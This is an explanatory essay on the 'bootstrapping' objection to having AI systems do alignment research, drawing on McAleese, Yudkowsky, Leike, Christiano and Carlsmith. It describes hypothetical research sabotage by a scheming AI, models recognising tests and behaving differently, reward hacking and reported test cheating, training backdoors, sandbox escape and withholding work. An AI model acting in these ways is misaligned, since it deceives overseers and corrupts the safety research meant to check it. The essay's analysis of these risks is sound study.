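# The bootstrapping objection to AI-assisted alignment research, and how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have answered it

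## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and the objection to it

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Alignment research is work on how to do this and how to tell whether it has worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, plan to have AI systems do much of this research, so that each generation of systems helps make the next, more capable one safe. An AI system that does alignment research with little human help is called an automated alignment researcher.

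The bootstrapping objection is that this plan is circular, because using AI to solve alignment requires an AI already aligned enough to trust with the work. (In computing, bootstrapping is a process that gets itself going after a small push from outside. Supporters of the plan also use the word, as praise.) The argument involves two systems. The first research system is the first AI to which a developer entrusts a large share of alignment research. Its successor is the more capable system that this research is meant to align.

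### The plan step by step

In *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, Stephen McAleese (2023) pieced together OpenAI's version from the company's published alignment plan and a podcast interview with Jan Leike, who then led its alignment work. It has four steps.

1. Build a system capable enough to do alignment research. Many alignment problems take text in and give text out, so a language model is the natural candidate. OpenAI tried GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, and got little useful research from it, so the candidate has to be stronger than that.
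2. Align that system with the methods that exist today. The main one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers like those they rated well. A refinement, recursive reward modelling, gives the raters AI helpers. It is one form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods of supervising AI on work that unaided people cannot judge reliably.
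3. Have the system look for better alignment methods. People do most of the research at first and shift towards supervising as the system improves.
4. Use the better methods on the successor, hand the research over to it, and go round again.

Leike proposed building a "minimal viable product for alignment", an aligned AI system about as smart as its makers, and running a great many copies of it to do alignment research. This would avoid having to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the ablest people, in one step. If the AI systems also design and build their own more capable successors, the process becomes recursive self-improvement, and AI-driven alignment research has to keep pace with AI-driven gains in capability.

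### Why developers want it

Human feedback works only while the people giving it understand what they are rating. McAleese expects them to lose that understanding once systems become superintelligent, so today's methods would fail when developers need them most. Researchers have to find new methods, and the field is small. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* opens by complaining that far fewer people work on aligning artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) than an outside observer would guess.

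Then there is time. If AI capabilities rise quickly, Leike argued, human researchers cannot keep up, whereas automated ones might do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. McAleese tested that figure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes instantaneous and people still do the rest at the old pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

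1 / (1 − *p*).

Automating half the work doubles the pace, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Doing a thousand years of work in a week requires a speedup of about 52,000 times, so the automated share, *p*, must reach roughly 99.998%. McAleese thought a smaller speedup more realistic. Suppose an AI produces a paper that would take a person 100 hours, and a person spends one hour reading and judging it. The speedup is 100 times, or nearly two years of research a week.

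Human review sets the limit in that example. McAleese's numbers imply that to get from 100 papers to 52,000 with the same staff, a reviewer could spend only about seven seconds on each. Hiring more reviewers would help a little, but mostly, anyone who wants the larger figure has to let AI systems do the checking as well as the research. Handing over both jobs is what makes the plan appealing, and it is also what the objection is about.

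Another motive McAleese gives for the plan is to speed up alignment work relative to the development of more capable AI. If solving alignment and building the first artificial general intelligence would each take ten years, cutting only the alignment work to one year would probably reduce the danger. Cutting both to one year would, he thinks, make matters worse, because law and regulation would fall further behind. This is a problem for the plan because a system good at alignment research would probably also be good at making AI more capable.

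In 2023 OpenAI promised the plan a fifth of the computing power it had secured, and set itself four years to align a superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment but remained deeply sceptical of the plan, because he could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder.

### The objection as an argument

Set out in premises, the objection runs as follows.

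1. The research will decide how the developer trains the successor and whether it releases it.
2. Nobody can rely on research from an untrustworthy system unless someone else has checked it.
3. People cannot check enough of the research to make up for the missing trust.

Conclusion: the first research system must be trustworthy from the start, and a trustworthy system is what the plan was going to deliver.

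The premises alone show only that the first research system has to be trustworthy, whereas the plan is meant to produce a trustworthy successor. The plan is circular only if making the first system trustworthy is about as hard as making its successor trustworthy. Most people who state the objection leave this equal-difficulty assumption unstated, but much of the dispute is about it.

A developer can deny premise 1 by keeping the AI's part in the research small. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth had ridiculed plans to have one "maybe-somewhat-aligned AI" help design another, comparing them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. *Utilizing AI for Alignment*, the write-up of a conversation with him, contains the retort that the field already uses AI, since every alignment researcher who runs a Google search is using a language model, BERT,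 and nobody has reason to worry that BERT is misaligned. The complaint in the comments on *Godzilla Strategies* is narrower, against plans in which one AI saving people from another is "the primary mechanism". The retort works for search tools but gets weaker as the AI's share of the research grows. Premise 1 looks hard to deny once the AI does most of the research, as the companies intend.

A different reply to premise 2 is that a system with its own objectives may still do sound research as long as bad research would gain it nothing, much as a company gets decent work from contractors who don't care about it. To rely on this, a developer has to know when the system's incentives change, which is itself a question for alignment research.

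The usual reply to premise 3 is that judging work is easier than producing it, especially with AI helpers. McAleese's comparison of one hour of judging with a hundred hours of producing is an example.

The remaining replies grant all three premises but reject the assumption that aligning an automated researcher is as hard as aligning a superintelligence. McAleese takes this position, which is why he thinks the word "bootstrapping" describes a solution. A petrol engine cannot start until its pistons move, and the pistons move only when the engine runs, so a small electric motor moves them first. Programmers write a compiler (a program that turns readable code into machine code) in the language it compiles, after building the first version in another language. In the same way, a crude alignment method might be enough for a weak research system, which could then find a better method. McAleese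 says that if the two systems are equally hard to align, the developer has gained nothing and now has both to align.

His examples are weaker support than they look. A driver knows at once when a starter motor fails, but a failed first alignment method may leave behind a system that behaves well under every test its makers thought of. The compiler is a closer analogy, since a compiler with a hidden flaw can copy the flaw into each later version it compiles.

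### Where the objection comes from

The phrase first described a plan that its author endorsed without enthusiasm. In *Bootstrapped Alignment*, G Gordon Worley (2021) argued from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimises hard for it. Worley concluded that any AI aligned by optimisation will go wrong under enough pressure. That left three options: build no AI, design one whose alignment follows from its construction, or build a "weakly" aligned AI, too limited to cause a catastrophe, and use it to work out the proper design. Worley thought only the last was realistic in a race against less careful developers, but warned that developers might overshoot and build something more capable than they intended, and that "we probably wouldn't even realize we overshot".

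Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for about two decades, used this catch to argue against the plan. He said in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he was asking only for justified grounds to believe that a powerful and useful system "will not kill literally everyone". "Aligned enough" in the objection therefore need not mean having perfect values.

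In 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment research, which included having AI do part of the work. That December, Rob Bensinger reported in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares considered this a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They disagreed with the plan but praised OpenAI for publishing one, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

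Yudkowsky gave his reasons in early 2023 in a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, transcribed in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*. An interviewer asked whether a nearly superintelligent AI could tell people how to solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that if the AI is motivated to give a correct answer, its makers have already solved alignment, so the proposal "reduces the problem of solving alignment to the problem of solving alignment". He said the companies were hoping that the AI would "do their homework for them", and called this "a chicken and egg scenario". On 29 March 2023, he wrote in TIME that OpenAI's declared intention was to have some future AI "do our AI alignment homework".

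Yudkowsky also told Bankless that alignment research is close to the worst job one could pick for a half-trusted AI, because it requires thinking about people, how adversaries exploit them, and how AI systems break. An AI working on nanotechnology could focus on chemistry and physics, and its claims would be easier to check. An outsider can verify the tensile strength of sapphire, he said, but listeners could hardly tell whether he himself was being truthful about alignment.

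McAleese argued later that year that an AI built to speed up alignment research should be easier to align than most. He and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they compare the research AI with different systems. McAleese compares it with an AI told to maximise human happiness, a goal so broad that almost any other task is narrow and well defined by comparison, while Yudkowsky compares it with an AI confined to one branch of engineering. If they are both right, the equal-difficulty assumption is false when the successor's job is very open-ended, but the first research system is still risky to build.

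Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the matter in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that no AI would be both capable enough to help with alignment and safe enough to use. They wrote that an AI at merely human level could not solve alignment, and an honest one would tell its makers so. An AI beyond humanity's best minds might solve it, but in their view nobody should build or trust such a system before the problem is solved. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) quotes this passage in order to dispute it. The book's companion page, *Resources for Chapter 11*, includes the question of whether people could direct AI to solve the problem for them. The answer matters to the whole book because, according to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, one of the book's explicit premises is that all existing plans are doomed.

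The essay argues that no such genius is necessary. Developers need agents they can trust with research tasks that take about a year, perhaps thousands of them at once. The essay argues that there is no clear reason why a system that learned to follow instructions on year-long tasks would stop following them on similar tasks. In the discussion below the essay, a critic objected that a trustworthy one-year research agent is closer to a solution to alignment than to anything developers have, so the reply assumes its own conclusion. This is the bootstrapping objection again, applied to a one-year agent instead of a superintelligence. The difference matters because experiments can provide evidence on whether anyone can train a trustworthy one-year agent, while nobody can test the equivalent question about superintelligence in advance.

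In November 2025 Michael Dickens made an argument against the plan that needs none of the three premises. He reasoned that companies planning to leave alignment to AI are conceding that they do not expect to solve it themselves. They are then facing a problem of unknown difficulty with an untried technique, where failure would be catastrophic, and he thought anyone in that position should not go ahead. His argument is about who carries the burden of proof, not whether the plan is circular or will fail, so a company could refute premise 2 or 3 completely without answering it. The best reply he could find for the companies was that someone else would otherwise build superintelligence by worse methods. He thought that reply was mistaken too, and complained that no one working directly on the problem had made it in an official capacity.

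### Three ways the plan can fail

People who first hear the objection tend to picture a treacherous AI, which is one possibility. Suppose a developer asks its first research system for a test of whether the successor is honest.

The research system may be scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It could then design a test with a flaw that lets the successor pass when it should fail, and write it up persuasively. This is research sabotage, which means deliberately doing safety research badly or misleadingly while appearing to do it well.

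The system may also try hard and report that none of the tests it devises works. Taken by itself, this is the least dangerous of the failures, because nobody has been deceived and the developer knows the research has failed. The danger is that a developer with a capable system and close competitors may go ahead anyway. One reader who answered Bensinger's challenge asked what procedures OpenAI had for holding back its next model until the alignment methods for the current one were ready, and could see no evidence of any.

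In the remaining case, the system works in good faith and produces a test that looks sound, but the successor can recognise it as a test and behaves differently elsewhere. The successor passes, and the developer releases it because neither the system nor its human reviewers noticed the flaw. This is an undetected error, made without any intent to deceive.

Only sabotage requires a hostile AI. A perfect detector of hidden objectives would rule it out, but would not reduce the risk that the research contains errors or simply fails. "Untrustworthy" in premise 2 therefore has to include a research system that is entirely loyal but whose results don't deserve reliance, like those of a loyal but careless accountant.

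Some bad research will come from reward hacking, which falls between sabotage and honest error. Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task, and a system trained on reviewers' approval can exploit the flaws in that measure. McAleese warns that such a system might learn to produce work that seems impressive rather than work that is valuable. It would not need a long-term plot to do this. The critic in the discussion of *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's model, was still cheating on one-hour programming tasks in 2025. In programming, a developer can at least check automatically whether the model has tampered with the code that tests its work.

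Such checks exist for crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, such as making a training run use less memory. Fuzzy tasks have no such test, and experts may disagree about the answer even after seeing all the evidence. The judgement that matters most for premise 1 is the overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of how likely a new system is to be safe. This task is very fuzzy, and both sabotage and error are hardest to catch in it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, discussed this problem in a May 2026 paper.

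### Four ways a document can treat the objection

A company that publishes such a plan can acknowledge the objection, rebut it, narrow its claims so that the objection no longer applies, or leave it unaddressed. It is easy to apply these categories too generously, because nearly every safety document includes a sentence on how hard alignment is.

| Treatment | Test | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
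| Acknowledge | The document presents it as a live problem that the plan relies on research from an AI which may not deserve that reliance | A general admission that alignment is difficult or unsolved |
| Rebut | The document gives a reason or evidence that one of the premises, or the equal-difficulty assumption, is false | A list of precautions with no argument that they are sufficient |
| Narrow | The document claims less for the AI's research, so that at least one premise no longer describes the plan | A modest passage in a document that elsewhere keeps the larger ambition |
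| Leave unaddressed | The document relies on AI to do alignment research, and no passage in it meets any of the other tests | Silence in a document that proposes no such reliance |

A company may, in one document, acknowledge the danger of sabotage, rebut the objection about checking and not mention undetected error, so the tests apply to each failure route separately. Acknowledging the objection also doesn't rebut it, since a developer can describe the circularity accurately and go ahead with the plan anyway.

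Distinguishing a rebuttal of the objection from a restatement of the plan needs the most care. "AI systems will help us to check the research" describes the plan. It rebuts premise 3 if the company also gives reasons to think that the checkers are reliable and would not share the blind spots of the system whose work they check.

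## How capable and how trustworthy the first research system must be

If the bootstrapping objection is right, the first research system must be trustworthy from the start. How strict this requirement is depends on how capable the system must be to do useful research. If a fairly weak system is enough, its developers can tolerate some flaws in its alignment.

### Two thresholds

If AI capability is simplified to a single scale, two thresholds matter. At the help threshold, a system speeds up alignment research appreciably. At the danger threshold, a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe despite the precautions around it. If AI reaches the help threshold first, developers have a period in which they can use it for research and survive a failure to align it. If it reaches the danger threshold first, developers need to have already aligned any system that is useful for alignment research,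 so the plan is circular, as its critics say.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, called the range between the thresholds a "sweet spot" in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He was unsure whether developers would be able to use it, especially for long. Neither threshold is fixed. Better security raises the danger threshold, and the other depends on what "appreciably" means, which could be anything from tidying up code to doubling the pace of the field.

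A wide gap is little use if AI progress races across it. Suppose that with people doing all the research, AI would take *T* years to get from the help threshold to the danger threshold. Now let AI multiply the pace of capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, by *c*, and the pace of alignment research by *a*. The crossing takes *T*/*c* years. The alignment research done on the way, counted in years at the old human pace, is

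*a* × *T* / *c*.

If *T* = 2 and both kinds of research go ten times faster, developers get two years' worth of alignment research in about ten weeks, the same amount they would have got without AI help. If alignment research goes ten times faster and capabilities research only twice as fast, they get ten years' worth. If the two speedups are swapped, they get about five months' worth. So the plan works only if the thresholds are in the right order and AI helps alignment research more than it helps capabilities research.

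### The case that danger comes first

Yudkowsky thinks the thresholds are in the wrong order. In *On AGI Ruin*, Mowshowitz summarises part of Yudkowsky's position as "Weak systems won't get it done", meaning that only a powerful AI could stop other people from building dangerous ones. This argument applies to any task big enough to end the danger. Yudkowsky also has reasons specific to alignment research, several of which Carlsmith collected in the notes to his own essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025).

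One reason, he told Bankless, is that a system that knows enough about people, adversaries and AI failures to prevent a disaster has much of the knowledge it would need to cause one. Carlsmith grants that this makes alignment research riskier than a narrow science. But he replies that developers train their leading models on internet text, which covers these subjects anyway, and he thinks the extra risk is worth taking.

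The other reason is that doing research well might itself make a system dangerous. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could train an AI "actress" to simulate him successfully without making it dangerous, because he thinks it would have passed the point where a mind starts "reflecting on itself and pulling itself together". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote a similar account of Soares's views, which Soares has broadly endorsed. In this account, a system has to keep asking what it is trying to do and why in order to do certain kinds of research well, and it may conclude that it wants something its makers never intended.

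Carlsmith calls the general form of this view "if science then scheming", and notes that it makes strong predictions about what science people can get from AI systems that don't scheme. If such systems did first-rate physics or biology, that would be strong evidence against the view. But a system that had begun to scheme would try to look like one that hadn't, so finding no scheming is good evidence of its absence only if the detection methods are reliable.

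### The case that help comes first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He took Yudkowsky to be assuming that AI would improve itself explosively before it became any good at other research, including alignment, and he thought this mostly unjustified. He expected AI systems to improve AI the way people do, by ordinary research and development, and to get better at it gradually. They would make small contributions by coming up with ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes, well before any system could double the pace of AI research. He thought a system that could double it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

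This supports the modest conclusion he drew. He said AI would speed up both kinds of research, and if it speeds them up equally, people end up with as much alignment research as they would have done unaided. The argument removes a reason to think self-improvement must be fatal, but he granted that it "doesn't make the problem go away".

Christiano also answered the worry that capable systems would hide their abilities until they had a chance to use them. He argued that training keeps selecting for impressive performance, so it favors systems that show their abilities over those that hold back, and that slightly less impressive systems will come before any very dangerous one. This seems right about abilities that trainers can see and reward, but it is less reassuring about research that looks impressive and is subtly wrong, since the same training would reward that too.

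He described his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", and he didn't expect much time between weak systems and very strong ones. In 2026 a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff, meaning a four-year doubling (usually of world economic output) before the first one-year doubling. If this second-hand report is accurate, he thinks a slow transition from weak to very strong systems is less likely than a fast one.

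Three months before Christiano's reply, Leike (2022) had argued for a low help threshold in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He asked only that the system be "sufficiently aligned". It wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Nor would it need contact with the real world or the open internet. It wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew about a topic, as long as it sometimes produced something helpful.

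Isolating the system would also raise the level of capability at which it becomes dangerous, so Leike was widening the gap between useful and dangerous capability from both ends. But he also observed that empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same sort of work as other machine-learning researchers. A system that does this work has to write code and run it on the developer's computers, so it can't be as isolated as one that only comments on ideas.

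The main drawback Leike saw was that a system that speeds up alignment research is probably close in design to one that speeds up AI progress even more. Machine-learning research might already be getting automated by the time the alignment system was much use. He thought this would probably happen anyway, in which case building the alignment system wouldn't change the overall pace. The plan may therefore not be to blame for raising *c*, but *c* still rises. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that the imbalance could be permanent, because capabilities researchers can measure their progress by revenue or chip production and recover from almost any failure, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

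Opinions varied widely in the LessWrong discussion of Leike's essay. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky had never really explained his view, yet saw a roughly 50-50 chance that AI would become better than people at advancing AI before the alignment progress came. Another guessed that developers would get useful alignment work out of superhuman but undeceptive systems for five to ten years or more. OpenAI has conceded that the threshold at which AI becomes useful for alignment research may coincide with the one at which it becomes dangerous. Neither the commenters nor OpenAI had a way to measure either threshold.

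Even if the thresholds are in the right order, developers have to stop between them. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* points out that it is hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. Progress could be gradual and predictable up to that point and then jump to superintelligence.

### Trusting motives and trusting outputs

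Leike didn't specify how aligned a system must be to count as "sufficiently aligned". *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a version of the plan with a fairly low standard, in which developers build agents for empirical alignment work and confirm that the agents are not scheming. Under the paper's definition of scheming, an agent that sometimes cheats on a test can still meet this standard, as can an honest agent that makes mistakes.

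Carlsmith separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. He gives the example of an employer whose review of an employee's code would catch innocent bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones. The review is still good enough if the employer has other reasons to believe the employee isn't hiding any. Similarly, the less a developer can tell from checking an AI's work, the more it needs to know about the AI itself.

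Suppose a developer wants to be sure that the program confining an AI agent never lets it write to files outside one folder. An engineer states this as a theorem in a formal language, and an untrusted AI produces a proof 100,000 lines long. A small checking program written by people, rather than a human reader, tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by the permitted rules, and rejects the proof if any line doesn't. The AI's motives hardly matter, because the checker would reject a bogus proof, and withholding a real one would only delay the developer.

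The developer still relies on the checker being sound and on the theorem matching what the engineer meant. The second condition is easy to meet for files and folders, but harder for a theorem that the successor never deceives its users. If the definition of deception covers only false statements, a successor that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements will satisfy it. As Carlsmith points out, formal methods can't establish that a formal definition captures the idea behind it. If the untrusted AI wrote the definition, the developer must still trust the AI.

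Suppose the developer asks the same AI which research direction to drop. The AI recommends dropping interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, because last year's results were poor. Every result it cites is real. If the developer follows the recommendation, the experiments that might have shown it to be wrong never happen. A scheming system would have a motive to recommend this, since interpretability might expose it. But an honest system could draw the same conclusion from the same results, and might write an identical recommendation.

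The developer could test the adviser on fifty past decisions whose outcomes are known. If it gets 45 right, that is decent evidence of competence but poor evidence of honesty, because a scheming system could answer all fifty as well as it can and be dishonest only about the decision that affects it. The developer could also keep a small interpretability team as insurance, but then it would be only partly following the advice to cancel that work. To follow it fully, the developer has to trust both the system's motives and its judgement. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about checking alignment research but makes an exception for interpretability, because people can see and verify the results, and a developer that cancelled the work would have no such results to verify.

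One commenter on Leike's essay argued that review alone can't reliably pick out alignment proposals that work, so researchers also have to trust that the system tends to produce them. The commenter illustrated this with made-up figures. Suppose that, of all texts of a certain length, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ would actually work. A promising proposal picked at random then has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, or about one in 10³⁰. Longer review shrinks the pool, but the commenter guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ proposals would still look promising to a top researcher with five years to think, which leaves odds of about one in 10¹⁵.

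Another commenter objected that the same counting argument would apply equally to human researchers, since nearly everything they could write that looks good would also be wrong. The reply was that people writing their own proposals know how they arrived at them, and can trust the process as well as the result. Both seem to be right. Human research does better than the count implies because researchers don't draw proposals at random; they are mostly trying to get them right, and their reviewers know this. Leike's earlier argument that people who can't evaluate alignment proposals won't be able to adopt good human ones either underrates how much people rely on knowing their colleagues.

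### Testable research first

Carlsmith built his proposal on this difference in how well people can test research. He borrowed Leike's term, "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), for AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would qualify, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. It could still be just as hard, so this argument doesn't refute the equal-difficulty assumption. Carlsmith thinks an alignment MVP is much easier to build, since superintelligence would bring problems of its own, but he admits that people can dispute this.

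He would start with empirical research, in which experiments constrain the ideas. One of his examples is the finding that language models trained on insecure code become misaligned more broadly. He is also hopeful about formal work such as proofs. People have a good record of judging both kinds of research, and experiments on AI models run at computer speed.

Conceptual research would come later. This includes defining agency, working out how AI systems might become dangerous, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. People can judge such work only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and political debate, where disagreements persist.

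To get from one to the other, he proposes using automated researchers to do a huge amount of empirical work on how to judge research. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the AI to reproduce them. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find the ones they missed on their own. Or they could train a model on easy physics problems, check how well it does on harder ones, and use the result to predict its behaviour on problems too hard for anyone to mark.

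Carlsmith notes that building the first alignment MVP may itself require conceptual research. If people need a lot of AI help with that research, he writes, then "on pain of circularity" the help has to come from something other than an alignment MVP. He is cautiously optimistic that they won't need that much help, because he expects building the MVP to require mostly more empirical research of the kind already being done. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't require doing a great deal of physics.

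The comparison works better for capability than for trust. The builders of a physics AI can test it against known results, but conceptual alignment research has few such results. Carlsmith also concedes that the safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual. It requires an overall safety assessment, which people must make under his plan before they have an automated conceptual researcher to help.

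He lists many ways the plan could fail:

- No amount of research at top-human level may be enough to align a superintelligence.
- It may be enough in principle, but developers run out of time, or give it too little computing power, staff and attention.
- The field is young, so there may be too little good research and too few experts to train a system on, or developers may not put in the work of making AI good at alignment research in particular.
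- Reviewers may reward work that plays to their biases or cheats on their tests, or may have no idea what to make of it.
- The system may be scheming, and sabotage its research, withhold its best work or try to escape the developer's control.

Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that reviewers' difficulties will hold up AI work in other fields too, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them. But a company may not be able to start again after a serious mistake in a safety case, as it can after a botched training run. Carlsmith also restates a critic's argument that the comfort is misplaced. According to the critic, developers will automate long tasks by training AI to seek people's long-term approval. This will work in most fields, but the failure that matters in alignment is an AI takeover, after which nobody can penalise the AI.

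Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. If the first research systems arrived soon and resembled those models, they might not scheme either. He added that each system could work on limited, short-term tasks and so would not need long-term goals. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with his definition of an alignment MVP, which covers every cognitive task in the research, because one of those tasks is judging whether the pieces add up to a working plan. Some authors, including Carlsmith, would also use systems they do not trust, under safeguards.

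### How much of the circle is left

These replies defeat the simplest form of the objection, in which any useful research system must already be fully aligned. A developer can use a proof from a system even if the developer doesn't know the system's motives. It can also use experimental results, though less safely, and the risk depends on how well reviewers catch errors. The system then has to be trustworthy only for work that nobody can test, and people could do that work themselves at first.

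Deciding which work belongs in that category is also a conceptual judgement, so people would have to do that themselves. They would also have to judge, without relying on the first research system's advice, whether that system was safe to use. They might have to do this close to a danger threshold whose position they didn't know.

Keeping this work for people also slows alignment research. Suppose conceptual work makes up a fifth of alignment research, and AI does the rest instantly. By Amdahl's law, alignment research then goes at most five times faster. If capabilities research meanwhile goes ten times faster, two years' worth of capabilities progress leaves time for only one year's worth of alignment research, half of what people would have done with no AI at all. To get more alignment research done than they would have without AI, developers would have to hand over the conceptual work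 before they could check it, or slow down capabilities research. Carlsmith calls restraint on capabilities "extremely important" even if the automation succeeds. He also worries that there won't be much of it, which is one of his reasons for wanting to automate alignment research.

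## Whether people can check the research an AI produces

How much research a developer can safely hand over to an AI depends on how well people can check it. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI claimed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. If people can review the research well enough, premise 3 of the bootstrapping objection is false. The first research system's trustworthiness then matters much less, because reviewers will reject its bad work.

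### Leike's case that judging is easier

Leike argued for the claim four months later, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wrote that in most fields, recognising good work takes less effort than producing it. Most computer scientists believe a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Football spectators who could never play professionally can tell which side is winning. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers can judge their staff in a small fraction of the hours the staff work; otherwise, promotions and firings would be more or less random.

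He also gave cases where checking is harder than producing. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of dietary supplements would need a laboratory to find out what is in the bottle, and many supplements don't contain what the label claims. So it matters whether checking alignment research is more like checking a smartphone or a supplement.

The closest case Leike offered was an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 hours in total to review. Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, which he called an incredibly high rate.

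Chance would produce much of that agreement. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of submissions, which is roughly normal for such conferences. If both chose at random, they would both accept one paper in 16 and both reject nine in 16, and so agree on 62.5%. At the same acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS and two similar venues. More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics and formulas. Many may be minor errors that don't affect the conclusions, but all of them remained after peer review.

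Leike claimed only that the principle holds for getting a paper into NeurIPS. He wrote that his examples don't prove it for alignment research, though he thought they were strong evidence for it.

Even if they do, checking research can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for reviewers to get right. If a sound plan for aligning a superintelligence took a thousand expert-years to produce and a hundred to judge, judging it would be ten times easier but still too much work for a small field with little time.

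Leike's own caveats were mostly about sabotage. He warned that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve the training code. Reviewers also can't just run a program to test it if they fear it will try to break out of its sandbox. Leike thought it might be easier to rewrite such a program from scratch than to find the flaw in it.

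A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* agreed that people can usually judge an AI's behaviour more easily than they could produce it, but thought judging its motives was a different and harder problem, probably beyond the interpretability tools available at the time. An AI with bad motives may choose its outputs to fool the evaluator, which would make its behaviour much harder to judge too. Leike accepted the point about behaviour. On motives, he said a lot depends on whether they come from the reward model, which developers can test extensively, or from some opaque process inside the AI.

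Leike proposed discarding any work that reviewers can't judge. Suppose an AI has learned to recognise large prime numbers but can't give any evidence that a particular number is prime, and it writes code that relies on such a number. Under Leike's rule, reviewers would discard the code, even though it may well be correct. This wastes some good work, but Leike thought a developer could accept that when the aim is alignment research rather than a competitive product. The rule depends on reviewers knowing when they have failed to judge something, so it doesn't protect against work they have judged confidently but wrongly.

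### How much AI critics help

The evidence OpenAI cited for AI assistance in 2022 came from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). In the study, people looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles, either alone or with eight criticisms written by a model. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a hard-to-spot flaw that the human author had planted. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and people with the criticisms found it 45% of the time.

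Leike was impressed because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard. He also suggested another explanation for the result, that the people doing the task may not have been very careful. That worry is fair, since even the assisted reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws in the summaries, although they had the original texts in front of them.

In the same experiments, the assistants sometimes detected that an answer was flawed without writing a criticism that pointed to the flaw. Leike thought this gap surprisingly small, but it worried him that it didn't shrink as models got larger. In its 2022 plan, OpenAI listed the related limitation that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

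Later critics did much better. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors then reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, yet the model caught substantially more bugs. It also reported bugs that weren't there, but contractors working with it raised fewer false alarms and caught about as many real bugs as it did alone.

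The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. The finding supports using AI to help reviewers. It also casts doubt on unassisted review, because OpenAI had been collecting those ratings to train its product.

By 2026 AI tools could review whole scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but the systems missed different errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Missing omissions would be a problem in safety research, where the flaw may be a control experiment that nobody ran or a failed test that nobody reported.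 Litvak didn't measure how often the tools flagged correct passages, and planted errors may not resemble the ones real authors make.

So OpenAI was largely right that AI can help people find errors. But each of these experiments needed somebody who had planted the errors or could confirm them once a critic pointed them out. Much of the dispute about alignment research is over errors that experts might not recognise even when someone points to them.

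### The ignorant client

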